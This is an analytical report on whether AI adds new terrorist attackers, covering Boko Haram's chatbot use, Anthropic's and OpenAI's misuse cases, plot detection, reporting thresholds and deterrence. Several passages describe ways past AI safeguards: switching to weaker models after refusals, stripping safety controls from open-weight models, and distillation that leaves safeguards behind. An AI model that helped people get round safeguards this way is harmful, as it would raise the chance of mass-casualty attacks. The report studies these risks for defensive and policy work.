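History gives some support to the view that AI would add new attackers. Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda had the motive but lacked the skill, and microbiologists, who have the skill, almost never have the motive. If hardly anyone now has both, giving the skill to even a few people with the motive would multiply the number who do.

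The opposing view is that lack of knowledge is only one of the obstacles novices face. They would also have to master physical work that takes practice, persist for months, and organize money, materials and a place to work. Someone who already has all this may be stuck on a single problem, which is the kind of thing AI is good at helping with.

When an attack has several stages, AI help with one of them adds most to the chance of success for people who are already likely to complete the others. Suppose an attack has three stages, and a specialist's chances of completing them are 80, 10 and 50 percent. The specialist's overall chance is 4 percent. A novice with chances of 5, 10 and 1 percent succeeds one time in 20,000. If AI raises the middle stage to 50 percent for both, each becomes five times as likely to succeed. But the specialist's chance rises by 16 percentage points and the novice's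 by 0.02, so it would take 800 novices to add as much risk as one specialist.

There could well be more than 800 novices for every specialist who wants to attack. The dispute therefore depends on both the size of each group and how much AI helps each person.

### A few capable actors against many novices

Suppose five capable actors attempt a mass-casualty attack each year, each with a 2 percent chance of success, and 500 novices also try, each with a 0.001 percent chance. On average, the capable actors would succeed once a decade and the novices once every 200 years.

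If AI doubles the capable actors' chance, it adds another 0.1 successes a year. For the novices to add as much, their chance would have to rise by this factor:

Factor needed = 1 + 0.1 ÷ novices' expected successes before AI

| Group | Number trying | Chance before AI | Successes a year | Change that adds 0.1 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable actors | 5 | 2% | 0.1 | Twofold, to 4% |
| Novices | 500 | 0.001% | 0.005 | 21-fold, to 0.021% |
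| Novices, larger group | 5,000 | 0.001% | 0.05 | Threefold, to 0.003% |

All these inputs are invented. A 21-fold rise could come from much smaller improvements at different stages, because they multiply. Fivefold gains at two stages would be more than enough, though a fivefold gain at only one would fall well short. Much therefore depends on whether AI helps novices throughout an attack or only with the planning.

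AI might also lead more people to try, by making the task look manageable. If three times as many novices tried and each was seven times as likely to succeed, the 500 would again add 0.1 successes a year. But 500 may be far too high. The illustrative estimates for mass shooters ranged from almost none to ten serious candidates a year, and for ten people to add 0.1 successes, each one's chance would have to rise by one percentage point.

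The comparison also counts every successful attack equally, however many people it kills. If a capable actor's attack killed ten times as many people as a novice's, the 500 novices would have to become about 200 times as likely to succeed to add as many deaths as the capable actors.

These figures support the second view as long as the work remains difficult. As it becomes easier, the first view gains support, because the capable actors' chance of success can rise at most fiftyfold before it reaches 100 percent. If everyone who tried succeeded, the 500 novices would carry out a hundred times as many attacks as the five capable actors. Both views may therefore be right, but about different levels of technology.

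The experiments described earlier suggest that AI has so far helped novices more with tasks on a computer than with work in a laboratory. *Dark Speculation* cites a 2024 exercise by RAND, a research organization, in which teams of researchers played attackers planning a biological attack. Access to a language model made little appreciable difference to how viable their plans were, though models have advanced a long way since. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the company's tests clearly put its 2025 models well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but that it can no longer give that assurance about its current models. Like its earlier statement about state programmes, this does not establish how much the models would help.

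In *Artificial Intelligence*, the US Government Accountability Office reports that it got four leading chatbots to produce feasible attack plans within hours rather than weeks or months, although the information was not new. Such tests cannot establish who would carry out a plan, so the behaviour of real attackers is important evidence.

### Boko Haram's AI units

Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University produced the most detailed account of a terrorist organization using AI. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* describes her study, which draws on 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram in northeast Nigeria. The interviewees came from both main factions of the movement, one of which is aligned with the Islamic State.

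The users were experienced fighters backed by an organization. Former members of the Islamic State faction said foreign operatives had trained selected commanders between 2023 and 2025, and that one session had about 30 to 50 leaders and fighters. In *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks*, Chow (2026) reports that a former commander remembered dozens of people watching a lesson on a big screen. Both factions then set up specialist units to question the chatbots and turn the answers into advice. Lower-ranking fighters generally could not use the tools themselves and had to pass their questions to commanders or the units.

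Former members said AI had helped the group make more powerful explosives, deal with faulty weapons and coordinate better. One said the group had lost 60 of the 200 fighters it sent on one attack, and later learned from AI that sending 20 sometimes made more sense. But Juelich does not measure how much AI improved the group's capabilities, or claim that any attack would have been impossible without it. Small Wars Journal (2026) interprets the study as evidence that, for now, AI may help such groups only with planning and troubleshooting.

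After trenches stopped a Boko Haram motorcycle assault on a Nigerian military base, the group's commanders reportedly asked a chatbot how riders could get across. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1624* (2026) records that 18 fighters reportedly died in training and that eight mastered the manoeuvre, after which the group attacked again and crossed the trenches. The advice was useful to Boko Haram partly because it could sacrifice people to find out what worked, whereas a lone attacker who made a fatal mistake in practice would have nobody to carry on.

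The interviews deserve to be taken seriously because Juelich had worked on the group for almost a decade, according to MCAC's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026), and members of rival factions gave similar accounts. But the interviewees were describing events from memory, and some may have credited AI with improvements that came from experience or from the foreign trainers. The database's editors found a Nigerian news report of a November 2024 attack that closely matches the motorcycle story, but the report does not mention AI.

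The study mostly supports the view that AI helps people who are already capable, at least of conventional violence. According to Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, former members said the group first used AI years before the interviews, so it has had time to build habits around these tools. If it decided to seek a biological weapon, it would start with money, discipline and a staff trained to use AI, but apparently without scientists. A group like this doesn't fit neatly into either of Karnofsky's populations. It has more of what an attack requires than a lone novice does, and AI might supply a larger share of what it lacks than of what the novice lacks.

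### Plots in Europe and North America

The attackers best known to Western police often have no organization to help them. ICCT's October 2026 analysis opens with a teenager whom Canadian police arrested in Montreal in late August on suspicion of planning a school attack. Police allege that the teenager used AI in the planning. ICCT examined twelve violent plots in which attackers had used chatbots, focusing on practical help rather than propaganda.

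A collection of cases like this can show that plotters use AI, but not that they would have given up without it. Many would probably have turned to a search engine, a manual or another extremist. To estimate how many attackers AI adds, researchers would need to compare these plots with similar ones without AI and see whether the AI users had less skill or got further.

The number of known plots is also small, at least eleven by ICCT's count. Europol's *EU TE SAT 2026* (2026) records 45 terrorist attacks in the European Union in 2025 alone, and attributes most attacks and plots to lone actors or small groups. Police do not publish every suspect's chat history, so the true number of AI-assisted plots is presumably higher. The known plots may also overrepresent careless amateurs, because asking a consumer chatbot about an attack leaves a record that investigators can find.

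More capable groups use the same tools. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports that the cell behind the Red Fort bombing was aligned with al-Qaeda, allegedly included several doctors, and had used ChatGPT.

Nothing so far suggests a surge of new attackers. *In Their Eyes* (Lecerf, Vlagyimirova and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 41 official reports from security services in 23 EU countries and found that the services considered the terrorist threat persistent rather than fundamentally transformed. But most of the reports appeared in 2025, so they provide little evidence of the latest models' effect. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, Subrahmanian (2026) also expects no overnight transformation, but thinks AI will lower the barriers to planning, recruitment and propaganda.

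Audrey Kurth Cronin argues, in Broekaret and Clarke's summary, that violent extremists tend to adopt technology that is cheap, simple to use and commercially available. This may help explain why they have readily taken up chatbots, which meet all three conditions, without moving on to CBRN weapons. A biological weapon meets none of the conditions, and advice from a chatbot does not change that unless it also makes the physical work much simpler.

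### The users Anthropic caught

An AI company can read what an attacker asked its model, which researchers and police usually have to reconstruct. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers accounts that the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026. The people it describes in both weapons development and biology already had relevant skills.

In one case, a group of engineers in northern Yemen was working on a guided rocket and two missile projects. They used Claude in place of human software engineers to write and test guidance software, running several copies at once and having one review another's work. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of their requests. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the group ever fielded a working weapon.

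Anthropic does not name any organization in this case. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* concludes from the context that it was the Houthis, the Iran-backed militia. The newspaper's inference is reasonable, since the Houthis have long controlled much of northern Yemen and have launched missiles from there.

AI saved the Yemeni group labour and may have filled a gap in its programming skills, but it did not enable people with no background to build missiles. Anthropic reports that in all four of its cases of direct weapons development, the users already had expertise in the hardware and access to it.

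The five biology cases involved working scientists, and Anthropic does not assert that any of them intended harm. Their research was "dual use", meaning it could have served medicine as well as weapons. One researcher spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Safeguards on the stronger models blocked this work, so the researcher used weaker ones, which Anthropic judged to have given mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design. In another case, a newer model, Claude Opus 5, drafted an entire grant application on a family of viruses in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the experimental plan.

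These cases give some idea of how AI can help a trained biologist, and suggest that it helps more as models improve. They are not evidence that dangerous experts are using AI to prepare attacks. A grant application is also far from a finished experiment, and further from a weapon. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in states it regards as adversarial, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

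Anthropic had access to the conversations, so its account of what users asked is fairly reliable, but its account of who they were and what they did next is less certain. Outsiders cannot check the biology cases because Anthropic withheld the names of people, institutions and countries. The company also chose its most notable cases rather than a representative sample. It uses them to argue that AI companies should offer their most advanced biology tools only to approved users, a policy that would affect its own business.

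Anthropic's safeguards also affect who appears in the report. They focus on keeping novices from recreating known biological weapons, and by design they allowed most of the work on novel toxins in two of the five cases. Claude would probably refuse a novice who asked openly for a weapon, and the exchange would make an uninteresting case study. The absence of successful novices may therefore reflect the safeguards as much as the novices' own limitations. If so, experts may be gaining more from Claude today, even though a model without safeguards might help novices considerably.

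### Why cybercrime looks different

Anthropic found that AI has made people with little skill much more capable of computer crime. It describes a political activist, several criminals and a state spy who each ran campaigns against many victims. It believes such campaigns would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. Investigators can no longer infer that a sophisticated attack came from a sophisticated group.

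This is the best evidence that AI can create capable attackers, but it comes from a field where nearly every step takes place on a computer. The attacker can test something, see at once whether it worked and easily try again. Aum's members could do none of this with bacteria. Cybercrime is therefore a poor guide to biological attacks today, but it indicates what could happen if automated laboratories made more of the physical work as easy to test and repeat.

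### Open-weight models

A company that runs its own model can refuse requests, close accounts and alert the authorities, but it can't do any of these things once people have downloaded a model. In 2026, Tech Against Terrorism, an organization that works against terrorist use of the internet, put terrorism-related questions to 27 models. Around a third of the responses would have given an attacker usable help, and open models with their safety controls removed complied with almost every request. ICCT describes the result as a third of the models being helpful, but the figure counts responses, and one model may answer some questions and refuse others. A helpful answer also doesn't necessarily make an attacker more capable.

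Novices probably have more to gain from these models than experts do. An expert can often get an answer from a protected model by asking a legitimate-looking scientific question, as the toxin researchers did. A novice is more likely to need basic, openly dangerous instructions that safeguards are meant to stop. If safeguards are the main reason novices now gain so little, a sufficiently capable open model could quite suddenly make AI more useful to them, without any new scientific discovery.

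The change might come before open developers catch up on their own, through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic accuses several Chinese companies, including the open-weight developer DeepSeek, of distilling Claude on a large scale without permission. In its own research, Anthropic found that distillation could pass on dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the copied answers contained little about those subjects. The original model's safeguards did not carry over. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, but its finding about distillation does not depend on whether the accusation is true.

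Capable groups would also benefit from open models, mainly because nobody could revoke their access. The Yemeni engineers had already built simulation tools that did not depend on Claude, so closing their accounts slowed them but may not have stopped them.

### AI agents

AI agents can carry out tasks with many steps under little supervision. They are directly relevant to the second view, which holds that novices lack persistence and organization as well as knowledge. Anthropic analyzed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It found that the most dangerous users differed from the rest in orchestration, or how well they coordinated AI tools across an operation, and no longer in technical skill.

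The Yemeni group had run its copies of Claude much like a small engineering team. A person working alone could do the same and so need fewer accomplices. Anthropic's researchers point out that improving any step of a military operation has typically required human experts, such as intelligence analysts or engineers. In the company's tests, models are making steady progress on simulated versions of this work.

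Specialists can use agents too. A biologist with a laboratory could have them search the literature, analyse results and plan the next experiment overnight. This would save the biologist more time than it would save someone with no results to analyse, so agents may at first widen the gap between specialists and novices.

The benefit to novices depends on how much of the project an AI agent can do without them. An agent could keep a plan up to date and suggest what to try after each failure, so a novice would need less discipline. But a novice who has to do the laboratory work by hand can still lose interest, run out of money or make a mistake that the agent never detects.

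## How plots are discovered, and what changes when AI replaces accomplices

Leakage, an attacker's disclosure of intent to other people before the attack, has often given someone a chance to raise the alarm. AI could reduce leakage by replacing accomplices who might reveal the plan. It could also create a new way to discover plots, because a company that runs a chatbot can see what its users ask.

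### Why groups are easier to discover

Any member of a plot might confide in a relative, lose heart or make a mistake. Suppose each has a 20 percent chance of exposing the plot, whatever the others do. For a plot with *n* members:

Chance of staying secret = 0.8<sup>*n*</sup>

In practice, members of a group influence one another. A strict leader may keep everyone quiet, while in a quarrelsome group several people may be ready to talk. Suppose that half of all groups are disciplined, with a 5 percent chance of exposure per member, and half are careless, with a 35 percent chance. The average is still 20 percent, but large groups stay secret more often than they would if every member had a 20 percent chance.

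| People in the plot | Stays secret if members act independently | Stays secret if half of groups are disciplined |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 5 | 33% | 44% |
| 10 | 11% | 31% |

The simple formula therefore overstates how quickly the risk of discovery rises as a group grows, though larger groups are still easier to discover. It also leaves out people who are approached but never join. Some refuse and go to the police, and some already work for the police, as Chkhikvishvili found in New York. *An exploratory analysis of leakage warning behavior in lone-actor terrorists* (Rose and Morrison, 2021) examined 31 American cases inspired by the Islamic State. It excluded three others because undercover FBI agents had convinced the plotters that they were dealing with Islamic State officials.

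Exposure stops a plot only if the authorities act on it. Despite having thousands of members, Aum Shinrikyo continued to operate for more than five years after murdering the Sakamoto family, partly because the police did not follow up the signs they had. In the simple formula, if the authorities act on only half of the exposures, the chance that a ten-person plot continues rises from 11 percent to 35 percent, so following up existing warnings can matter as much as collecting new ones.

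### How often lone attackers tell someone

CNA notes in a summary of the research that lone actors are harder to catch than members of a group because they leave few traces. That fits the calculation, but many lone actors still tell someone about their plans.

Gill, Horgan and Deckert (2014), in *Bombing Alone*, studied 119 people who had carried out or planned lone-actor terrorism. They found that the attacks were rarely sudden and that other people generally knew something beforehand. Rose and Morrison report that family or friends knew of the specific intent in 64 percent of these cases, and that others knew details of the preparation in 58 percent. Ellis and Pantucci (2016), in *Lone-Actor Terrorism*, found less leakage among 120 European lone actors, even though they also counted disclosures of extreme views. Ellis and Pantucci relied on public reporting, which often left gaps.

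An FBI study of 52 lone attackers in the United States between 1972 and 2015 found a still lower figure, with at least one person knowing about the planning or preparation in a quarter of cases, HSToday reports. But bystanders had expressed concern about the attacker's behaviour in every case, according to Good Morning America's *FBI stresses prevention, says offenders are 'rarely completely isolated'*. The largest sample of mass shooters comes from *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings* (Peterson, Erickson and colleagues, 2021), which used an earlier version of the Violence Project's database.

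| Study | Sample | What others knew |
|---|---|---|
| Gill and colleagues | 119 lone-actor terrorists, including some who only planned an attack | Specific intent in 64% of cases |
| Ellis and Pantucci | 120 European lone actors | Extreme views or intent in 46% |
| FBI | 52 US lone attackers | Planning or preparation in 25% |
| Peterson and colleagues | 170 US mass shooters, 1966 to 2019 | Intent to do harm in 46%, and a planned shooting in 21% |

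The estimates probably differ partly because researchers chose their cases differently. The FBI examined attacks that took place, so its figures leave out plots that a worried friend reported in time and are likely to understate leakage among all plotters. The sample used by Gill and colleagues includes plots that never reached an attack. Police may have discovered some of those because somebody knew about them, so this sample is likely to overstate leakage.

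These studies mostly concern guns, bombs and knives. A CBRN attack would usually take longer to prepare, so other people would have more time to notice something, but there are too few cases to measure the difference.

### Why tips from family and friends matter

Of the 79 mass shooters who disclosed an intent to do harm, only two told the police and three told a mental health professional, according to Peterson and colleagues. Fifty told a partner, relative, friend, neighbour, classmate or someone at work. The authorities could learn of most of these warnings only if whoever heard them reported them.

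People close to a potential attacker are often reluctant to report their concerns. OODA Loop, describing the FBI's research on active shooters, explains that people may fear wrongly labelling someone they love as a killer. Once they do report, the police may struggle to decide what to do if nobody has yet committed a crime.

The response to one warning can affect whether people give another. Peterson and colleagues found more leakage among shooters who had previously been suicidal or had received counselling, which they interpret as a cry for help. They warn that criminal charges alone could make such a crisis worse, and that a poor response could discourage people from disclosing their plans. A parent may also be more willing to report a child if the likely result is treatment rather than prison. These are reasons to offer help early, although some threats still require an arrest.

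Screening people by their characteristics is a poor substitute for these tips. The head of the FBI unit behind the lone-offender study told reporters that no checklist could show whether a person was a threat, according to UPI (2019). *The Base Rate Study* compared lone-actor terrorists with 2,108 people from the general population and found that the terrorists were more likely to be unemployed, to have criminal convictions and to have a diagnosed mental disorder. But millions of harmless people share each of these traits, so the traits are less useful than a report from a friend who knows that someone has recently begun to talk about killing.

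### How AI could remove a witness or become one

Suppose AI did the work of four members of a five-person plot. In the simple calculation, the chance of staying secret would rise from 33 to 80 percent. To bring it back to 33 percent, the AI company would have to detect and report 59 percent of such plots.

This probably overstates what AI can replace. A chatbot can replace an adviser but not a supplier, and the Palm Springs bomber allegedly still relied on a supplier. Plotters without helpers may also be less likely to succeed, so the danger may not grow as fast as plots become harder to discover.

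Accomplices are also not the only people who learn of a plot. Lone attackers had no accomplices by definition, yet around half of them still disclosed something, mostly to people who had no part in the plan. AI does not remove partners or colleagues from attackers' lives, but attackers might tell it what they would otherwise have told those people. If leakage is partly a cry for help, some people will direct it at a chatbot that answers at any hour, and a friend who would have worried will never learn of it.

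An AI service that runs on the company's own computers may keep a much fuller record of a conversation than a friend would remember. That record can help prevent an attack only if someone recognizes the danger in time. In both the Palm Springs and Florida State cases, the conversations became public only as evidence after the attack. ICCT's dataset of AI-assisted plots does not show how many plots went undiscovered.

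### The users who asked ChatGPT about poisons

In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons. The newspaper's findings, summarized in *Report Says ‘Hundreds’ of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026), came from current and former employees of AI companies and from outside specialists. Experts who later reviewed the conversations considered some of the answers dangerously accurate. OpenAI banned the users but did not notify the authorities.

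OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the requests concerned poisons. It said that it designs its models to refuse harmful requests, that it can identify and disrupt attempts to obtain dangerous biological information, and that it refers cases to the police when it judges the danger credible and real.

The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* adds that executives reportedly told staff the models should not refuse too often, because refusals might block health researchers. That is a legitimate reason to limit refusals, but a company can answer a researcher's question and still ask a specialist to look at a worrying account.

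The report does not establish that hundreds of people were planning attacks. A person might ask about poison out of curiosity, for a novel, to test the chatbot, to end their own life or to kill one particular person. Carus's historical cases suggest that poisoners are much more likely to target one person than a crowd. But banning users does not show why they asked. Careful follow-up on even a few of them would have given a better idea of how many such users are dangerous, which is information that estimates of intent lack.

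### What OpenAI knew before Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and wounded several others in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia (Ali, *B.C. reviewing legal options against OpenAI in Tumbler Ridge tragedy*). OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account about eight months earlier. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, explained what had happened in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon.

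An automated system detected the account in June 2025 and passed it to human reviewers. They closed the account, but saw no "credible and imminent planning" and decided not to inform the police. After the police released the attacker's name, OpenAI found that the same person had used a second account, which its system for catching repeat offenders had missed.

OpenAI's software detected the first account and people read the alert, but the case fell below the company's threshold. Banning the account did not keep the attacker off ChatGPT, and OpenAI lost track of someone it had already judged worth reviewing.

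O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may pose an imminent risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. Under the new criteria, the company would have referred the June 2025 account to the police. It also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return.

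OpenAI had made some of these changes before the letter, but Global News could not get the company to say exactly when. The date matters because OpenAI could have reviewed accounts it had already banned if the new criteria were in force before the shooting. Solomon later said that OpenAI would apply its new standards retroactively, but a company spokesperson did not specifically confirm this in BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*.

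In September 2026 British Columbia sued OpenAI in California. The province claims that "one telephone call to the RCMP [Canada's federal police] could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (Tech Times, 2026) states that the lawsuit "reveals" that OpenAI never delivered the safety reforms it had promised, but no court has yet ruled on the lawsuit's allegations.

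A call to the police could have prevented the attack, but nobody can say how likely that was. It would have given them eight months to speak to the attacker and the family. What they could lawfully have done depends on what the ChatGPT conversations contained. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret* reports that the company has failed to keep those conversations confidential, so outsiders may soon be better able to judge.

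### Canada's proposed law

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34 in June 2026. The bill would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly" and to have crisis protocols for cases involving self-harm, suicide or violence (The Canadian Press, *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'*, 2026). A new Digital Safety Commission could issue guidance on when a service should contact the police, according to GALA, a network of advertising lawyers. Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* indicates that companies would not have to search proactively for harmful content.

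The bill leaves the hardest question, when to call the police, to later guidance. British Columbia's attorney general welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). The bill had not become law by October, when the justice minister tabled a statement on the rights it could affect. That statement, Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), includes freedom of expression and protection against unreasonable searches among them.

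### Where to set the threshold

As with the screening of laboratory staff, even an excellent detector will flag mostly innocent people. Suppose a service has 500 million users, 50 of whom are planning a mass killing. Its software flags 90 percent of the plotters, or 45 people, and wrongly flags one in 10,000 other users, or about 50,000 people. Human reviewers then decide which of them to report.

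A broad review that looks for any serious risk of violence might refer 80 percent of the flagged plotters and 1 percent of the others. A strict review that requires a credible and imminent plan might refer 20 percent of the plotters and 0.05 percent of the others.

| Rule | Plotters reported | Innocent people reported | Plotters missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report everyone flagged | 45 | 50,000 | 5 |
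| Broad review | 36 | 500 | 14 |
| Strict review | 9 | 25 | 41 |

All the inputs in this example are invented. Reporting everyone would overwhelm the police with useless tips, because only about one in 1,100 people reported would be a plotter. The broad review improves this to about one in 15, and the strict review to about one in four. The broad review catches four times as many plotters as the strict one, but it also reports 20 times as many innocent people.

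Whether that is a good exchange depends largely on what happens to those 500 people. A visit from a mental health worker does much less harm than an armed search or a permanent police file. CIPPIC, a Canadian internet-law clinic, reports that Solomon and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed having Canadian experts assess flagged conversations before anyone calls the police. This review could make a lower threshold more acceptable if the experts work quickly and keep no records on people they clear.

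Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, opposes lowering the threshold. He argues that the same standard would presumably extend to emails, text messages and stored documents, because technology companies handle nearly everything people write. He would instead have companies publish their rules for escalating a case and how many reports they make each year. An Epoch Times opinion piece, *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, predicts that unclear duties and heavy fines would lead companies to report too much. That is plausible, because a company can be sued for failing to report someone, while a person it wrongly reports may never find out.

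Too much reporting could also reduce safety, because people who fear the police may stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts, and it then couldn't direct them to a counsellor. Geist's proposal to publish the figures would help whatever threshold a country chooses, because nobody outside the companies can now compare missed attacks with false alarms. But publishing them would not have changed the decision about the Tumbler Ridge account. OpenAI's revision, which the company says would have led it to report that account, is good evidence that its earlier threshold was too high.

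A requirement that the danger be imminent suits a shooting better than a weapon that takes months to develop, because the authorities need to intervene long before an attack with such a weapon is near. For CBRN weapons, a rule should give more weight to the possible harm and less to timing. Applying it would also require reviewers who understand the science, because legitimate biologists ask many of the same questions as plotters. The researchers in Anthropic's biology cases would have been easy to mistake for them, and a false report to the police could end a career.

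No reporting rule covers a model that someone runs on their own computer, because the developer cannot see the conversation. As open-weight models improve, companies will be able to see a smaller share of what capable models do, and discovering plots will depend more on the people around the user.

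## Deterring and dissuading non-state attackers

Deterrence and dissuasion aim to keep people from starting a plot, so that there is none to discover. Governments can try to make potential attackers expect punishment, failure, or the anger of people whose support they need.

Deterrence by punishment threatens to harm attackers, or something they value, if they go ahead. Deterrence by denial makes an attack look unlikely to succeed, or not worth much if it does. Dissuasion through norms makes the act seem shameful to the attackers or their supporters. According to the Wilson Center's *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism*, punishment aims at an enemy's intentions and denial at its capabilities. But denial must also affect intentions to count as deterrence rather than just defence, as when a lock persuades a thief not to attempt a break-in.

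A simple formula shows where each method acts:

Value of an attempt = (chance of success × benefit of success) − (chance of punishment × cost of punishment) − cost of the effort

Suppose a group's leader sees a 20 percent chance of success, values success at 100, expects a 50 percent chance of a punishment valued at −30, and values the effort at −10. The attempt is worth 20 − 15 − 10 = −5, so the leader does not try. For a suicidal attacker who doesn't care about punishment, the same attempt is worth +10. Denial could still deter this attacker by lowering the expected chance of success to 5 percent, which makes the value −5. Norms could deter by reducing the value an attacker places on success.

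All these quantities are the attacker's own estimates, which may be wrong. The attacker will also compare the result with the value of using a gun or a bomb, so someone who gives up on using a CBRN weapon may still kill people.

### Whom punishment can reach

In *Global Counterterrorism*, the political scientist Alex Wilner explains that a deterrent threat has to be clear, severe and credible. Many people thought terrorists could not be deterred because they seemed irrational and suicidal and had no territory to threaten. In *WMD Terrorism*, Ackerman and Jacome (2018) likewise note that terrorists usually lack a "return address".

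*Deterrence and Influence in Counterterrorism* (Davis and Jenkins, 2002) argues that a terrorist organization is a system of people with different things to lose. A bomber may welcome death, but a wealthy financier probably wants to go on enjoying his money. Leaders, recruiters, suppliers and sympathetic clerics also have reasons to be careful. The same reasoning applies to attackers without an organization. The Palm Springs bomber died in his attack and could not be punished, but the threat of punishment might deter someone from supplying the next bomber.

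Davis and Jenkins also see a difficulty in deterring al-Qaeda, because deterrence offers an enemy safety in return for restraint, and the United States was trying to destroy the group whatever it did. Wilner's *Fencing in Warfare* replies that a state can fight a group and still deter it from one kind of attack, as armies have done in wars between states. For this to work, the state must be able to punish the group more severely than it already does, which may not be possible against insurgents who already face its full force.

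A government can also put pressure on a third party. Sin (2024), in *Conceptualizing Deterrence of Terrorism in the Era of Strategic Competition*, gives the example of the United States warning Iran that it will hold Iran responsible for attacks by Hezbollah. Davis and Jenkins go much further and suggest threatening any state that even tolerates terrorists who are acquiring such weapons, on a lower standard of evidence than usual. This could backfire, because a threat deters only if guilty governments expect worse treatment than innocent ones, and a low standard of evidence narrows that difference. The invasion of Iraq showed that states can punish a government by mistake.

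Harsher sentences may do little to deter individuals. Sin cites a 2023 study by Wolfowicz and colleagues that found that more arrests and convictions deter terrorism but longer sentences do not. If this holds for CBRN plots, better investigation would deter more people than heavier penalties.

The table gives a rough judgement for each actor, based on the cases in earlier sections.

| Actor | Punishment | Denial | Norms |
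|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders of political groups | Moderate, as many value their lives and organization | Strong if failure would waste scarce people and money | Strong if they need public support |
| State sponsors | Strong if investigators can trace the attack | Moderate, as a failed attack still risks exposure | Moderate, as they need allies and trade |
| Suppliers and financiers | Strong | Weak if they profit whether or not the attack works | Varies |
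| Criminals | Strong, as they want to enjoy the money | Strong if the crime looks unlikely to pay | Weak |
| Insiders | Moderate, as they have careers to lose | Strong where colleagues oversee the work | Moderate |
| Apocalyptic groups | Weak | Weak while they trust a prophecy | Weak outside the group |
| Suicidal lone attackers | Very weak | Moderate if they expect to fail | Weak |

### Making failure look likely

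Davis and Jenkins argue that even hardened terrorists dislike operational risk. A foot soldier may accept death but be much less willing to die in a mission that achieves nothing. Denial may therefore deter some people whom punishment cannot. A reviewer of *Deterring Terrorism*, a collection edited by Wenger and Wilner, considered the need to shift from punishment to denial the most important lesson of its essays on weapons of mass destruction.

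Sin distinguishes between denial that prevents particular actions, denial that strengthens defences, and resilience, which limits the damage from an attack. Checks on orders of dangerous materials are an example of the first, detectors of the second, and vaccine stocks mainly of the third. Vaccines don't protect against chemicals, which CBRN attackers have used most often. NDU Press lists making an area unusable for a long time among the reasons for seeking CBRN weapons, and rapid decontamination would help counter that aim.

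A defence deters only people who know about it and believe it works. A secret detector might limit the harm from an attack without discouraging anyone from trying one. Governments can partly solve this by announcing that a defence exists and keeping the details secret. But they cannot easily correct an attacker's overconfidence. Aum Shinrikyo's biological attacks failed repeatedly, and the group still tried again. A chatbot would weaken deterrence if it flattered a novice about a hopeless plan, but might strengthen it if it described the chances of failure honestly.

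Safeguards on AI models may discourage a novice who depends on one chatbot, but only if the novice has no good substitute. Zhang reports that in August 2025 OpenAI compared its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b with its best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting. The open model, whose safeguards users can remove, scored only 1.2 percentage points lower. As open models improve, deterrence by denial will have to rely more on controls on materials and equipment, and on public health.

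Too much protection also has a downside. Davis and Jenkins warn that if every threat shuts down a building or an airport, even incompetent terrorists can cause great disruption. Attackers have less reason to strike a country that recovers quickly.

### When supporters' opinion matters

Sin credits Wilner with the idea of deterrence by delegitimization, which means undermining the arguments that make violence acceptable to a group's supporters. *Islamic State and Al-Nusra* (Chapman, 2017) compares two groups that could both carry out basic chemical attacks and had religious and retaliatory arguments for doing so, but used chemical weapons very differently. Chapman attributes the difference to whether each group's strategy constrained their use. The comparison suggests that religious permission matters less than whether an attack would damage the group's plans, though two groups are too few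 to prove this.

Al-Qaeda's leaders have tried to weaken the norm. Harmouch describes Abu Muhammad al-Masri presenting such weapons as just retaliation, citing American use of depleted uranium and white phosphorus in Iraq and Israel's conduct in Gaza. A foreign government would struggle to rebut this argument because al-Qaeda's supporters already regard it as the enemy. Clerics and former members might have more success, if nobody thinks a foreign government is paying them.

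Davis and Jenkins wanted respected people in the Middle East to condemn mass-casualty weapons, but they doubted that moral appeals would be enough. More controversially, they proposed encouraging writers there to describe the retaliation and disease that an attack on the United States could bring to the region. They rejected developing biological weapons for retaliation because the United States would lose moral authority by doing so. Fear of an epidemic would not deter someone who wants everyone dead, and graphic articles about epidemics would also publicize the weapon.

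### Tracing an attack

Investigators use microbial forensics to try to establish where a biological agent came from. They compare the genetic and chemical features of the attack material with those of samples from laboratories, patients, animals and the environment. A close match can narrow the search, but its value depends on how many other stocks share those features and how many of them investigators have sampled.

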